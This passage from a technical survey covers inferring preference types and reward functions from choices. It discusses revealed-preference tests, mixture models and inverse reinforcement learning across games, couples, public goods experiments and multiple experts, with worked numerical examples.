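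Cosaert (2019), in *What Types are There?*, represents the problem as a graph. Each dot is a person, and a line joins two people whose purchases directly contradict each other. If the dots are coloured so that no line joins two of the same colour, each colour is a type, and the fewest colours that work is the fewest types needed to remove all these contradictions. Cosaert also uses cluster analysis to assign people to types, and applies the methods to Dutch data on labour supply.

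The graph for Ann, Ben and Cal has no lines, so one colour is enough, although no single utility function explains all three players' choices. A method that only compares pairs of purchases can therefore find too few types. This cannot happen with two goods, because any cycle of three or more purchases then includes two purchases that directly contradict each other.

Four or five types is the minimum needed to explain the 500 observations. The same choices are also consistent with 500 different utility functions, so the low number is weak support for fitting one reward function to a large group. Surana (2025), in *How different are we?*, criticizes the earlier methods generally for finding only the least variety in preferences that could explain the data.

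They can also err in the other direction by treating a mistake as a difference in taste. One careless purchase can put a person in a separate type. The usual remedy is to infer a preference for the chosen bundle only if the rejected one was cheaper by more than some percentage. Ann, Ben and Cal each spent 2 when the alternative cost 1, so they could count as one type only if the observer assumed they were willing to waste half their money. Surana warns against using this percentage to measure how much people's preferences differ, because people with similar incomes who face similar prices will look alike whatever their tastes. Mixture models, which fit several reward functions at once, allow for mistakes by treating choices as probabilistic.

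### How much a pass is worth

If a whole group passes the test, so does every pair within it. But a group can fail even when every pair in it passes, as in the example of Ann, Ben and Cal, and a high pass rate among pairs is weak evidence that a large group will pass.

Suppose 99% of the pairs among 500 people are consistent. The other 1% of the roughly 125,000 pairs is more than 1,200 conflicts, and even one conflict means the whole sample can't be one type. Cycles like Ann, Ben and Cal's may also exist, and checking pairs wouldn't reveal them. An observer who checked a few dozen pairs and found no conflict would therefore have learned very little about whether the whole group is one type.

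The result also depends on how many choices each person has made. Each extra choice is another chance to find a conflict, and a group offers far more of these chances than a pair does. So when a group passes the test and each person has made only one or two choices, the most likely explanation may be that the test was too weak to detect a conflict.

When a group's choices don't fit one preference, the way people are divided into types can depend on the rule the observer uses. For the three shoppers, a rule that breaks ties at random puts each pair together a third of the time. A rule that goes through the names in alphabetical order and adds each person to the first group they fit always puts Ann and Ben together and leaves Cal alone. Nothing in their choices suggests that Ann is more like Ben than like Cal. Both rules give the same number of types, so that number is safer to rely on here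 than the membership.

Surana instead measures how far apart two people's rankings could be. This distance is the share of pairs of bundles that the two people rank in opposite orders, from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for exactly reversed ones. Since choices reveal only part of a ranking, Surana calculates the lowest and highest distances that fit the data.

For Ann and Ben, these bounds are 0 and 1. The lower bound is 0 because they could both rank the goods 1, 2, 3. The upper bound is 1 because Ann's order could be 3, 1, 2 and Ben's the exact reverse, 2, 1, 3. They pass the test, but this reveals nothing about how similar they are. If Ann then makes a second choice that puts good 2 above good 3, the two must agree about those goods, and the upper bound falls to 2/3. Someone who wants to assume similar rewards needs the upper bound, which a test that only looks for contradictions doesn't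 provide.

Surana calculated these bounds for households in an American panel survey and used them to sort the households into a small number of types. These types gave significantly more accurate predictions of purchases outside the sample, and narrower conclusions about welfare, than groups based on observed characteristics. This may be because characteristics such as age and education explain only part of why people's choices differ, as Surana argues from earlier work.

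An experimenter who can choose the options is in a better position. Kumar (2026), in *Identifiable Preference Types and Optimal Menu-Choice Experiments*, studies when choices can sort people into given types without revealing any differences within a type. For example, an experimenter can group people exactly by which of three products they find acceptable, meaning better than nothing, by asking three questions that each offer one product or nothing. Fewer questions would not be enough. But Kumar proves that no set of questions can group people exactly by their two favourite acceptable products, ignoring order. Any set that identifies everyone's two favourites also separates some people who have the same two.

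This limit matters more for privacy than for inference, because learning too much is rarely a problem for an observer. The first half of the result is more useful here. An arbitrator who only needs to know which proposals each person would accept can ask about them directly, and can treat people as one type for that purpose even if their full reward functions differ.

### Preferences over other people's money

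The test also applies to goods that the chooser does not consume. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, applied it to experiments in which people divide money between themselves and someone else at different rates of exchange. The chooser's own money is one good and the recipient's is the other. This sorts people by how they value the two.

Suppose each subject has 12 tokens to keep or pass to a recipient. In one round, a token is worth 1 if kept and 2 if passed. In another, it is worth 2 if kept and 1 if passed. The table shows how three kinds of subjects would divide the money, with the subject's own amount first.

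| Chooser | Keep 1 or pass 2 | Keep 2 or pass 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the most for itself | 12, 0 | 24, 0 |
| Wants the largest total | 0, 24 | 24, 0 |
| Wants equal amounts | 8, 8 | 8, 8 |

The selfish person and the one who wants equality fail the test when their choices are pooled. In the first round, the selfish person took (12, 0) when (8, 8) was available. In the second, the person who wants equality took (8, 8) when (12, 0) would have cost only 6 tokens, which shows a strict preference for (8, 8).

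The selfish person and the person who wants the largest total pass the test together, although they make opposite choices in the first round. Someone who valued another person's money half as much as their own (an altruism level of 1/2) would be indifferent in that round and would keep everything in the second, so one utility function explains all four choices. The two people's real altruism levels are 0 and 1, so an observer who pooled their choices would fit the data perfectly but describe neither person correctly.

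A third round, in which a passed token is worth 3, separates the two people. The selfish person still keeps 12, although passing 8 tokens would have given the recipient 24. The selfish person therefore strictly prefers (12, 0) to (0, 24). The person who wants the largest total chose (0, 24) in the first round when (12, 0) was available, so the two can no longer be grouped as one type.

Such experiments avoid the difficulties of a game because only one person chooses, so the observer knows exactly which outcomes the chooser turned down. But having only one chooser makes the results hard to carry over to games. Suppose the numbers in the running game are amounts of money, and a player cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors. Cooperating with a cooperator requires an altruism level above 2/3, and defecting against a defector requires one below 1/4, so no single level explains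 both choices. The player might want equal amounts, since both choices lead to an equal split, or it might reward people who treat it well and punish those who don't. A giving experiment can help tell these explanations apart, because the recipient has done nothing to deserve reward or punishment.

### When the options depend on what others do

An observer could try to apply the test to a game by treating the co-player's action as setting the player's menu of options. In the running game, a player facing a cooperator chooses between mutual cooperation and defecting alone, while a player facing a defector chooses between cooperating alone and mutual defection. The menus need not look like a shopper's budget, because *An Algebraic Approach to Revealed Preference* (Freer and Martinelli, 2021) gives versions of the axiom that apply to any sets of options.

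These two menus have no outcome in common, so rankings from one can't link with rankings from the other to form a cycle. A player in the running game therefore passes the test whatever it does. If the observer allows indifference, any number of players pass together as one type; otherwise, the test only sorts players by what they did. The test doesn't include comparisons between outcomes with different co-player actions, which are the comparisons that the hidden term h(s) changes.

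When testing shoppers' choices, the observer can assume that more is better. This rules out a shopper who is indifferent between everything, and it makes a cheaper bundle strictly worse than some bundle the shopper could have bought by also spending the money left over. Games have no general equivalent of this assumption, so a reward of zero everywhere fits any play, even if the observer requires all players to share one reward function. Passing the test is therefore informative only if the observer has excluded such solutions on other grounds.

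Extra assumptions can link menus. Freer and Martinelli consider the assumption that adding the same amount of one good to two bundles doesn't change which is better. If the good is the player's own money, then a player who prefers (5, 0) to (3, 3) must also prefer (2, 0) to (0, 3), because the player gets 3 less in both outcomes. The player's choice in a second game that offers these two outcomes could then contradict the choice in the first.

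Simultaneous moves are also a problem because players don't know which menu they face. Two stag-hunt players with identical rewards may act differently because they expect different things of their partners, and an observer who ignores this will put them in separate types. To apply the test correctly, the observer has to either know what each player believed or assume, as in equilibrium analysis, that those beliefs were right.

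### Couples

When we can't see who made each choice, a household can look inconsistent even though each member is consistent. Suppose a wife and husband take turns deciding what to buy. She buys one unit of good 1 for 2 when good 2 costs 1, and he later buys one unit of good 2 for 2 when good 1 costs 1. As a household they have contradicted themselves, because each time they passed up a cheaper good that they chose the other time.

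In *It's complicated*, Hubner (2026) uses the ordinary axiom to sort single people into types and a weaker one for couples, which allows for two people with different preferences. Hubner asks whether people in couples have the same preferences as single people. Since the data show only what a couple buys together, Hubner can't compare a husband with a single man directly. Instead, Hubner replaces the husband's and wife's preferences with those revealed by a single man and a single woman, and checks whether the couple's purchases would still make sense. Hubner repeats this for many combinations and tests whether the ones that work can account for what couples and singles buy overall.

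Hubner tested whether single and partnered people have the same mix of preferences, and rejected this hypothesis in household panels from the Netherlands, Russia and Spain. This matters for any method that learns about a player by changing its partners, such as Villin and Dimitrakakis's, because such methods assume that the player wants the same things in every group. However, the mix could differ even if nobody's preferences change when they form a couple, because people with certain preferences may be more likely to find a partner. The test also relies on assumptions about matching, including that people choose partners for their characteristics and not their identity.

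### Testing the group as a whole

An observer can ask whether a group's joint choices were good for its members, rather than what each player wants. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other available outcome would make one player better off without making another worse off. Snow and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Data-Driven Mechanism Design via Multi-Agent Revealed Preferences*, extend Afriat's theorem to this question. They prove that observed joint strategies are socially optimal for some set of utility functions if and only if a system of linear inequalities has a solution. Their social optima are a subset of the Pareto-optimal outcomes. Players may randomise, and their utilities may be any smooth, increasing functions with diminishing returns.

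If the inequalities have no solution, Snow and Krishnamurthy measure how far they are from having one and call this distance the Pareto gap. They use it to improve the rules of a game without knowing what the players want. A designer tries some rules, watches how people play, calculates the gap, and adjusts the rules in the direction that seems to reduce it. Snow and Krishnamurthy prove that this process converges to the rules with the smallest gap. If a gap remains, no rules of the kind under consideration would make the observed play socially optimal.

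A gap of zero is harder to interpret than a positive one, because it shows that the outcome would be best for players with some utilities, but not that the actual players have them. Two people who always defect in the running game might be stuck in a Prisoner's Dilemma, or they might be the players described earlier, who dislike their co-player's cooperation and like mutual defection best. Snow and Krishnamurthy's restrictions on utility exclude some such alternatives, but their theorem is still about whether suitable utilities exist. A designer who stops once the gap reaches zero may have found good rules, or may have found rules under which the players' behaviour doesn't reveal their losses.

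Passing the test also does not show that the players share a reward. A team with a common reward can pass, but so can selfish players with different tastes if their rules happen to lead them to a good outcome. The group acts as if one person were in charge, much as economists sometimes treat a whole market as one representative consumer, but none of the players may actually have that person's preferences.

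Tests of equilibrium play examine the players' reasoning more directly. In *Revealed Preference Tests of the Cournot Model*, Carvajal, Deb and colleagues (2013) developed one for firms that compete by choosing how much to produce. A firm that sells one more unit earns the price minus the cost of making that unit, but slightly lowers the price of everything else it sells. In equilibrium these effects balance, so a firm's markup (the price minus the cost of its last unit) equals its output times the fall in price. The fall is the same for every firm in the market, so a firm that sells twice as much as another must have twice the markup.

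Suppose the price is 10, and one firm sells 10 units while its rival sells 20. The rival's markup can't exceed 10, because its costs can't be negative. The smaller firm's markup is half as large, so it can't exceed 5, and its last unit must cost at least 5 to make. Later the price falls to 4 and the smaller firm sells 12 units. If its costs haven't changed, and each extra unit costs at least as much as the one before, its last units cost at least 5 to make but sell for 4. No pattern of demand can make these two observations consistent with equilibrium.

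The observer can reach this conclusion without knowing either firm's costs or how demand shifted between the two dates. This is possible because the observer already knows most of each firm's reward, namely that it wants profit and that profit is revenue minus cost. If the firms' choices fail the test, the firms may be colluding, their costs may have changed, or one of them may have misjudged what the other would produce.

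## Grouping players by fitting several reward functions

A consistency test can put a player in a separate type because of one careless choice, and it doesn't measure how strong anyone's preferences are. A mixture model allows for mistakes. It assumes that each player makes logit choices according to one of K reward functions, and it estimates those functions and the probability that each player has each one. But the observer has to assume that the logit rule is right, and usually that everyone has the same η.

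### Fitting a mixture

Let r₁ to r_K be the reward functions, and let φ_k be the share of players who have r_k. Write P(aᵢₜ | xᵢₜ, r_k) for the probability that a player with r_k would have made player i's choice in round t. The situation xᵢₜ includes what the player expected of its co-players. The likelihood of everyone's choices is

L = product over i of [sum over k of φ_k × Lᵢ(r_k)],

where Lᵢ(r_k) is the product of P(aᵢₜ | xᵢₜ, r_k) over all of player i's rounds. The product over rounds is inside the sum because each player keeps the same reward function throughout.

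No formula gives the best values directly, so the observer starts with a guess and repeats two steps. The first calculates how probable it is that player i belongs to type k:

zᵢₖ = φ_k × Lᵢ(r_k) / [sum over j of φ_j × Lᵢ(r_j)].

The second step refits each reward function k to everyone's choices, weighting player i's choices by zᵢₖ, and sets φ_k to the average of zᵢₖ over the players. The likelihood never falls, and the observer stops when it no longer rises.

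For example, three players in the running game each play ten rounds against a constant defector, and they defect 9, 6 and 1 times. With η = 1, the observer assumes two types and guesses that one gains 1 by defecting and the other loses 1. The middle player's choices are about 7.4 times as likely with a gain of 1 as with a loss of 1, so the player has an 88% probability of being the first type. Refitting changes the gains to 1.15 and −1.71, which raises that probability to 99%. The estimates settle near 1.1 and −2.2. The value of 1.1 is a compromise between the first two players, since fitting each separately would give gains of 2.2 and 0.4.

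*Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) describes how this approach developed. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues combined clustering with inverse reinforcement learning in 2011, but the observer had to fix the number of types, K, in advance. Choi and Kim removed this requirement in 2012 with a prior that allows any number of types, although each reward still had to be a weighted sum of known features. Bighashdel and colleagues kept the flexible prior and replaced the weighted sums with neural networks. All types share one network that turns a state's raw features into more useful ones, and each type has its own small function that computes its reward from them. These methods were for experts who each act alone, so an observer who applies them to a game has to treat the co-players' behaviour as part of the situation.

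Under the flexible prior, a player joins an existing type with probability proportional to the number of other players already in it, and starts a new type with probability proportional to a constant α. If six players are in one type and three in another, and α = 1, the tenth player has a prior probability of 0.6 of joining the first type, 0.3 of joining the second and 0.1 of starting a third. The observer multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the player's choices under that type's reward, picks a type at random in proportion to the products, and then updates the rewards. Types with no players left are removed.

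### Choosing the number of types

Adding a type never lowers the best achievable likelihood, so the observer needs another criterion for when to stop. One is how well the model predicts choices it wasn't fitted to. Another is the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), p log n − 2 log L, where p is the number of parameters, n the number of observations and L the maximized likelihood. A lower BIC is better, so an extra type improves the score only if it raises 2 log L by more than it raises p log n.

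Bighashdel and colleagues tested what happens when K is wrong. They simulated experts with between one and six different reward functions on a grid of 1,024 squares, and compared their flexible method with versions that always assumed two or five. Assuming too few or too many made the learned behaviour worse on the original grid and on new ones. Assuming too few means fitting one reward function to experts who want different things, and assuming too many leaves less data to fit each one.

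Even with the flexible prior, the researcher has to choose α, which affects how many types the method finds. In their simulations with three true reward functions, values between 0.5 and 1 worked best, while lower values produced fewer types and higher values produced more. They could check their results because they knew the true reward functions. For 1,000 players, the expected number of types under the prior alone is about 7 if α = 1 and about 47 if α = 10, and an observer of real people doesn't have the true reward functions to check which is closer.

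The population may also have no true number of types. Suppose players' gains from defecting are spread evenly between 0 and 2. After ten rounds each, the standard error of a player's estimated gain is about 0.7, which is larger than the standard deviation across players (about 0.6), so one type will probably look sufficient. After 1,000 rounds the error is about 0.07, and the same population will seem to contain many types. The number of types found therefore depends on how many rounds the observer watched. Partial pooling, which lets each player deviate from a group estimate, suits such a population better than a list of types.

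Extra types also compensate for errors in the choice model. If the model assumes a single η, players who differ only in η may end up in separate types. The same may happen if the model is wrong about what some players expect from their partners.

### Same tastes, opposite actions

Grouping players by what they do is simpler than fitting rewards, but it can give a very different answer. Consider Chicken with milder rewards than before:

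| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Row swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row goes straight | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Dan and Eve both have these rewards. Each does best to go straight if the other swerves and to swerve if the other goes straight. With η = 3, they can settle into a quantal response equilibrium in which Dan goes straight 93% of the time and Eve 7%. Any method that clusters players by their actions will put them in different groups, even though their rewards are the same.

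Let G be a driver's gain from going straight against a swerver, and H the gain from going straight against someone who also goes straight. Dividing the log-odds of each driver's choices by η gives

0.93G + 0.07H = 0.86 for Dan, and 0.07G + 0.93H = −0.86 for Eve.

The same values, G = 1 and H = −1, solve both equations, so a mixture with one type fits the two drivers perfectly, and BIC will be worse with a second type. One type is enough only if the reward function can depend on the partner's action. An observer who averages over the partner's actions, as in the reduction by Fu and colleagues, will conclude that Dan likes going straight and Eve likes swerving.

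That conclusion fits the data equally well, so the reason to choose one type is that it is simpler. Changing the partners would show which explanation is right. Suppose Dan meets someone who goes straight 93% of the time, and Dan expects this. If the players share the same tastes, he will now go straight only 7% of the time, but if he just likes going straight, he will still do so 93% of the time.

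The opposite mistake, grouping players whose rewards differ, is also possible. Fay gets only 2 for going straight against a swerver, so unlike Eve she prefers that both swerve. Against a partner who always goes straight, Eve and Fay both swerve 95% of the time, so neither clustering their actions nor fitting their rewards can separate them. Their choices differ against a partner who always swerves, where Eve goes straight 95% of the time and Fay swerves 95% of the time.

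In some settings an observer can group only actions, not players. Public records of stock market orders don't identify the traders, so nobody can collect one trader's choices and infer a reward function from them. In *K-SHAP*, Coletta, Vyetrenko and Balch (2023) train a single model to predict orders from the state of the market, calculate how much each market feature contributed to each prediction, and group orders for which these contributions are similar. The groups are meant to correspond to strategies, such as following a trend or offering both to buy and to sell. A trader who uses two strategies for one purpose would have orders in two groups.

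### Contributors to a public good

The largest application to people's behaviour in games, *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026), uses both kinds of grouping. It analyses 50,390 decisions by 2,938 participants in earlier public goods experiments. In each round, every participant gets some tokens and decides how many to contribute to a common project. Each contributed token pays a fixed amount to every member of the group. If that amount is 0.4 and the group has four members, a contributor loses 0.6 per token while the group gains 0.6. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma with more players and more than two actions. After each round, participants see the average contribution of the others.

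Hausladen and colleagues first cluster participants by the shape of their contributions over time. Suppose one person contributes everything until round 3 and nothing afterwards, and another does the same until round 7. Their contributions differ completely in rounds 4 to 7 if compared round by round. Dynamic time warping stretches the two series so that the drops line up, and the distance between them becomes zero. The clustering applies this to two series per participant at once, the participant's own contributions and the others' average.

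The table shows the six clusters in ten-round games. The last column measures how well members fit their cluster, from −1 to 1, where 0 means the average member is about as close to another cluster as to its own.

| Cluster | Contributions | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Free riders | Near zero throughout | 0.47 |
| Switchers | Jump between high and low | 0.00 |
| Threshold switchers | Start high, drop suddenly and stay low | 0.10 |
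| Farsighted free riders | Start high and decline, mostly near the end | 0.05 |
| Unconditional cooperators | Stay high even if others contribute little | 0.29 |
| Consistent cooperators | Stay high in groups where others contribute | 0.48 |

The combined index for choosing the number of clusters was highest at five, but Hausladen and colleagues chose six to balance statistical fit and interpretability. They then used six for the other game lengths.

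Their second step is a form of inverse reinforcement learning in which each player has two reward functions, called intentions, and may switch between them between rounds. The model estimates the probability that each intention was active in each round, whereas an ordinary mixture assigns a player to one reward function for the whole game. Hausladen and colleagues labelled the intentions cooperative and defective after comparing them with the players' contributions. Free riders and the two groups of steady cooperators kept the same intention for most of the game.

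A cluster counts as Switchers if its members' inferred intentions hardly correlate from one round to the next, change with a probability above 35%, and cross the 50% line in more than a quarter of rounds. These clusters contained 628 people, or 21.4% of participants.

| Rounds in the game | Participants | Switchers |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1,110 | 456 (41%) |
| 10 | 362 | 123 (34%) |
| 20 | 498 | 49 (10%) |
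| 30 | 968 | 0 |

Hausladen and colleagues present the Switchers as an explanation for people whom earlier studies classed as "confused" or "other". They put these residual groups at between 16% and 32%, but the figures aren't really comparable. The 32% comes from a study of contests, and a figure of 24% from a study of a dynamic decision problem. A third figure, 18.5%, is the initial probability that a participant makes a random error, not a share of people. The closest comparison is an earlier clustering of public goods data by Fallucchi and colleagues, which left 16.5% of participants unexplained.

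Unlike earlier work, the clustering found no group of conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others do. A meta-analysis that Hausladen and colleagues cite classified 61% of people this way, based on experiments that ask participants what they would contribute at each level of the others' average. The clustering may have split these people between two clusters, because the same person would keep contributing in a generous group, like a consistent cooperator, but soon stop in a selfish one, like a threshold switcher. This is the same problem as with Dan and Eve, and the second step can't correct it because it estimates rewards separately within each cluster.

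### What switching could mean

Hausladen and colleagues chose two intentions because adding the second improved predictions of new data more than adding any later one. BIC rose with every added intention, which would normally favour using only one. However, judging by the reported numbers, they seem to have calculated BIC from an average log-likelihood instead of a total, in which case the penalty for extra parameters would outweigh almost any improvement in fit.

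A more basic problem with this evidence is that the comparison between different numbers of intentions used all participants together, before they were separated into clusters. Free riders and steady cooperators need different reward functions, so a second intention would improve the predictions even if nobody ever switched. The improvement shows that people differ, which an ordinary mixture with one reward function per player could also represent.

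The evidence from the Switchers is weak too. They change intention with a probability of 39% to 48% per round. If it were exactly 50%, the intention in each round would be independent of the last. The player would then choose with fixed probabilities in each situation, and a single reward function with logit choice can produce any such probabilities, so nobody could distinguish a player with two alternating intentions from a player with one intention and a lot of noise. Hausladen and colleagues say the pattern is not noise, but they also attribute the model's poorer fit for this cluster to highly random behaviour.

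They suggest that Switchers are still exploring and settle down with experience, since longer games have fewer of them. This would be learning rather than a change in what people want. But the games differed in more than length. The seven-round games, which contain almost three quarters of all Switchers, came from one earlier study with groups of 10, 40 or 100 people, while some of the 20-round games allowed punishment. A better test would be whether people in the 30-round games switched as often in their first seven or ten rounds as people in games of that length.

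The model can also misclassify a strategy as a change of reward. Someone who contributes until others stop, and then never contributes again, may have wanted the same thing throughout. The same is true of a selfish player who contributes early to keep the others contributing and stops near the end. The model uses only the others' current average, sorted into five levels, so it has to represent a reaction to earlier rounds, or to the approaching end of the game, as a new intention. Hausladen and colleagues recognise both strategies in their clusters and acknowledge that similar contributions may have different motives.

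They conclude that patience can prevent unnecessary breakdowns of cooperation, because a Switcher who defects will often soon cooperate again. That prediction holds whether Switchers' intentions change or they are just erratic. But Switchers' contributions hardly respond to other people's (a correlation of 0.14, compared with 0.41 for the other types), so patience would do little to encourage them. Patient players would also lose a lot if the defector was actually a free rider.

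### Whom a player acts for

Players can also be grouped by whose interests they serve. Two hunters with the same tastes may compete for one hare, and either may team up with a hunter whose tastes differ. In *Theory of Minds*, Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019) infer teams from the players' movements in a stag hunt with three hunters, two stags and two hares. A hare is worth 1 to whoever catches it. A stag is worth 20, but at least two hunters must reach it together and split the reward.

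For each possible set of teams, the model predicts how each hunter would move. Teammates have a common reward, the sum of their individual rewards, and plan as if they were one player. A hunter without a team tries to maximize its own reward. The observer then updates the probability of each set of teams by Bayes' rule, using logit choice to allow for the hunters' mistakes.

Shum and colleagues showed nine short scenes to 37 people and asked at three points in each how likely each pair was to be cooperating. The model's estimates closely matched theirs, often after a single move. In one scene, two hunters seemed to be cornering a stag until one turned aside for a hare, and both the people's and the model's estimates changed. People were less confident than the model overall, but in one scene they recognised a team sooner. Giving cooperation a higher prior probability brought the model's estimates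 closer to theirs in that scene. Averaging over all possible teams also matched people's estimates better than using the single most likely arrangement. The model predicted people's guesses about the hunters' next moves with a correlation above 0.7, and did better than a model without joint planning.

These results show that the model's judgments match people's, but not that they are correct about the hunters. A selfish hunter who expects a partner to go for the stag will go too, because half a stag is worth 10 and a hare only 1. Approaching a stag together is therefore weak evidence that two hunters care about each other's rewards. Larger groups are also difficult, because the number of ways to divide hunters into teams grows from 5 for three hunters to 115,975 for ten.

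A relationship can affect what people do together even if it doesn't change how much they value each other's welfare. Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, give the example of two people who share a burrito by taking bites from it. Close friends may find this easy, while colleagues may find it awkward even if they care a lot about each other's success. The model subtracts two costs from the reward of an action, the physical effort and a discomfort equal to

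risk × (1 − I)^γ.

Here risk is how much the action exposes the two people to each other, I is the intimacy of their relationship from 0 to 1, and γ is a constant, not a discount factor. With γ = 1 and a risk of 4, the discomfort of sharing is 4 for strangers but only 1 for a couple with I = 0.75. If the food is worth 3 and sharing takes no effort, the couple will share it and the strangers won't. If the strangers are so hungry that the food is worth 6, they will share it too, so sharing is weaker evidence of intimacy.

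Chen and colleagues tested this in six preregistered experiments with 1,554 people. Participants read stories and judged what the characters wanted, how much effort the alternatives would take or how close the characters were. A language model supplied the actions the characters could have taken instead. People's judgements changed as predicted. For example, they inferred less intimacy from a shared burrito if a knife was hard to get. The model's predictions correlated with the average judgements at about 0.99. Averaging over scenarios removes much of the variation, so the model would predict individual answers less well. As with the hunters, the experiments tested readers' beliefs about relationships, not the relationships themselves.

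If the account is right, it is harder to learn about a player by watching them with new partners. Someone who shares food with a friend but not with a colleague may want the same food in both cases and care equally about both people. An observer who leaves out discomfort will attribute the difference to a change in appetite or altruism. The model also treats the pair as a single decision-maker, so it can't represent a person who shares reluctantly. It assumes that the two people agree, which an observer might want to test.

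### Grouping by known payoffs

Grouping is easier if the observer knows what players earned. *Learning and Solving Many-Player Games through a Cluster-Based Representation* (Ficici, Parkes and Pfeffer, 2008) averages the payoffs each player received from each action and clusters players with similar averages. Its example is a market where many vendors choose locations. Drinks sellers all gain from being near sandwich sellers and lose from being near each other, so they form a natural group. *Structure Learning for Approximate Solution of Many-Player Games* (Li and Wellman, 2020) clusters players by what each would earn from every action if the others kept their current strategies.

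Both methods aim to simplify games that are too large to solve directly, and both need payoffs, either from records or from a simulator. An outside observer usually sees only the players' actions. Someone watching the vendors would see where they set up, but not how much they earned or would have earned elsewhere.

Even when payoffs are known, clustering players by them can separate players with the same tastes. Against Eve, Dan earns an average of about 3.7 by going straight and 2.9 by swerving. Against Dan, Eve earns about 0.3 by going straight and 1.1 by swerving. Clustering would put the two drivers in different groups, because their payoffs depend on their positions as well as their tastes. This is less of a problem in games with hundreds of players, where everyone faces nearly the same crowd.

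If payoffs record what each player values, they can also reveal differences that choices cannot. For example, they separate an ordinary player of the Prisoner's Dilemma from the one described earlier who dislikes its co-player's cooperation, while a mixture fitted to choices will always treat the two as one type.

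## What is gained by assuming one reward for a group

An observer who has watched each player for only ten rounds has little data for estimating several reward functions. Fitting one reward function to the whole group uses all the data for a single estimate. Assuming a shared reward has other advantages, but they depend on different meanings of "shared reward".

### More data for each estimate

The first benefit requires only that players have similar rewards. Suppose the observer wants to know how much each player gains by defecting against someone who always defects. The players' true gains vary around the group's average with variance τ². The observer sees n rounds from each of N players, and each round gives an observation of one player's gain with noise of variance σ².

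If the observer estimates each player separately, by averaging that player's n observations, the expected squared error is σ²/n. If the observer instead uses the average of everyone's observations for every player, the error has two sources. The player may differ from the group, which contributes τ²(1 − 1/N), and the group's average still contains some noise, which contributes σ²/(nN). Pooling is therefore better when

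τ²(1 − 1/N) + σ²/(nN) < σ²/n.

Subtracting σ²/(nN) from both sides and dividing by 1 − 1/N leaves

τ² < σ²/n.

The number of players drops out, so pooling can pay off with only two players, although it pays off more with many.

For nearly indifferent players who make logit choices with η = 1, σ² is about 4. Let τ² be 0.1. After 10 rounds each, σ²/n is 0.4, which is larger than τ², so pooling is more accurate than estimating each player's reward separately. The two methods are equally accurate at 40 rounds, and by 100 rounds σ²/n has fallen to 0.04 and separate estimates are more accurate. If the players defect 99% of the time, σ² is about 100 and pooling stays more accurate for about 1,000 rounds.

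Pooling gives better estimates on average, but not for every player. In a large group with 10 rounds each, it is less accurate than estimating each player separately for anyone whose gain is more than about 0.63 from the group's average. If the gains are normally distributed, this is about one player in 20.

The calculation also assumes that choices carry information about the quantity being inferred. Even combining a thousand players' choices reveals nothing about h, the part of a player's reward that depends only on the co-players' actions.

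The comparison also assumes that the players' errors are independent. If the players all react to the same rumour, their errors will be correlated and won't average out. With a correlation of ρ between any two players' average errors, the condition becomes τ² < (1 − ρ)σ²/n. After 10 rounds with ρ = 0.8, the right-hand side is only 0.08, so pooling gives the worse estimate.

Finally, the players must be exchangeable, meaning that before seeing their choices the observer has no reason to expect one player's gain to be higher than another's. An observer who knows that half the players are buyers and half are sellers should pool each half separately.

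### What two experts reveal together

If players have exactly the same tastes, observing several of them can also reveal information about their shared reward that no amount of data on one player would. In games with many steps, many rewards fit one player's choices equally well because of shaping. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) show in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that observing a second player can remove this ambiguity if that player faces a different environment or discounts the future differently. Each player in their setting, called an expert, acts alone, so in a game the observer would have to treat the co-players as part of the environment.

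Let v(x) be the total value an expert expects from state x onwards. The observer can guess any v, and exactly one reward function will fit both that guess and the expert's logit choice probabilities π:

r(x, a) = (1/η) log π(a | x) + v(x) − γ × sum over x′ of T(x′ | x, a) v(x′).

With X states, one expert's formula leaves the observer free to choose X numbers, one value of v for each state. A second expert has its own π, v, γ and T, but if the two experts share a reward, both formulas must give the same r. Setting the formulas equal gives one equation for each state and action, with 2X unknown values in total. These equations determine the reward up to a constant if and only if their matrix has rank 2X − 1. Villin and Dimitrakakis use the same condition for one player observed in two groups. Assuming a shared reward lets the observer use a second person instead of observing the same player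 in a second group.

The room example shows how different discount factors help. The rewards of 9 for entering, −1 for each step inside and −10 for leaving cancel out when γ = 0.9. With γ = 0.5, entering and staying is worth 9 − 1 = 8, so a player with these rewards usually goes in, while one with no rewards still chooses at random. An observer who sees both a patient and an impatient expert can therefore tell which rewards they share. This works only if the experts' actions affect which states they reach.

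Observing more experts doesn't reveal how they value things they can't influence. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts can identify the full reward if part of the state, such as the weather, changes regardless of what anyone does. For example, the experts' choices wouldn't show whether they like sunshine.

The observer may not need to identify the full reward. In one simulation, experts crossed a grid while a random wind pushed them. Watching four experts with different winds did not identify the reward, but it was enough to predict the best behaviour under any other wind distribution. In general, the observer can predict the best behaviour in new surroundings when watching an expert there would add nothing to what the observer already knows about the reward.

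Another simulation modelled a firm's investment decisions with 400 states, including random changes in productivity that the firm couldn't control. The matrix had a rank of 552, well short of the 799 required. But when Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features (sales, capital and investment), observing two experts was enough to determine it exactly. In practice, the observer must also estimate how actions change the state, and small errors in these estimates can make the estimated matrix pass the rank test when the true matrix fails it.

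If the experts' rewards differ, the equations may have no solution, which would show the observer that the experts don't share a reward. In a simulation with 18 states and five actions, there were 90 equations and the matrix had rank 35, leaving 55 independent checks. But rewards can differ and still pass every check. Suppose a patient person (γ = 0.9) is indifferent to the room, while an impatient one (γ = 0.5) gets a reward of 4 for every step that ends inside it. An observer who assumes they share a reward will find one that fits both perfectly: 9 for entering, −1 for staying and −10 for leaving. Because the rank condition holds, this reward is unique up to a constant, but it is not the true reward of either person.

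Rolland and colleagues also suggest watching a single expert whose surroundings change over time. The observer then has to assume only that this person's tastes stay the same, not that different people share them.

### Thousands of agents as one

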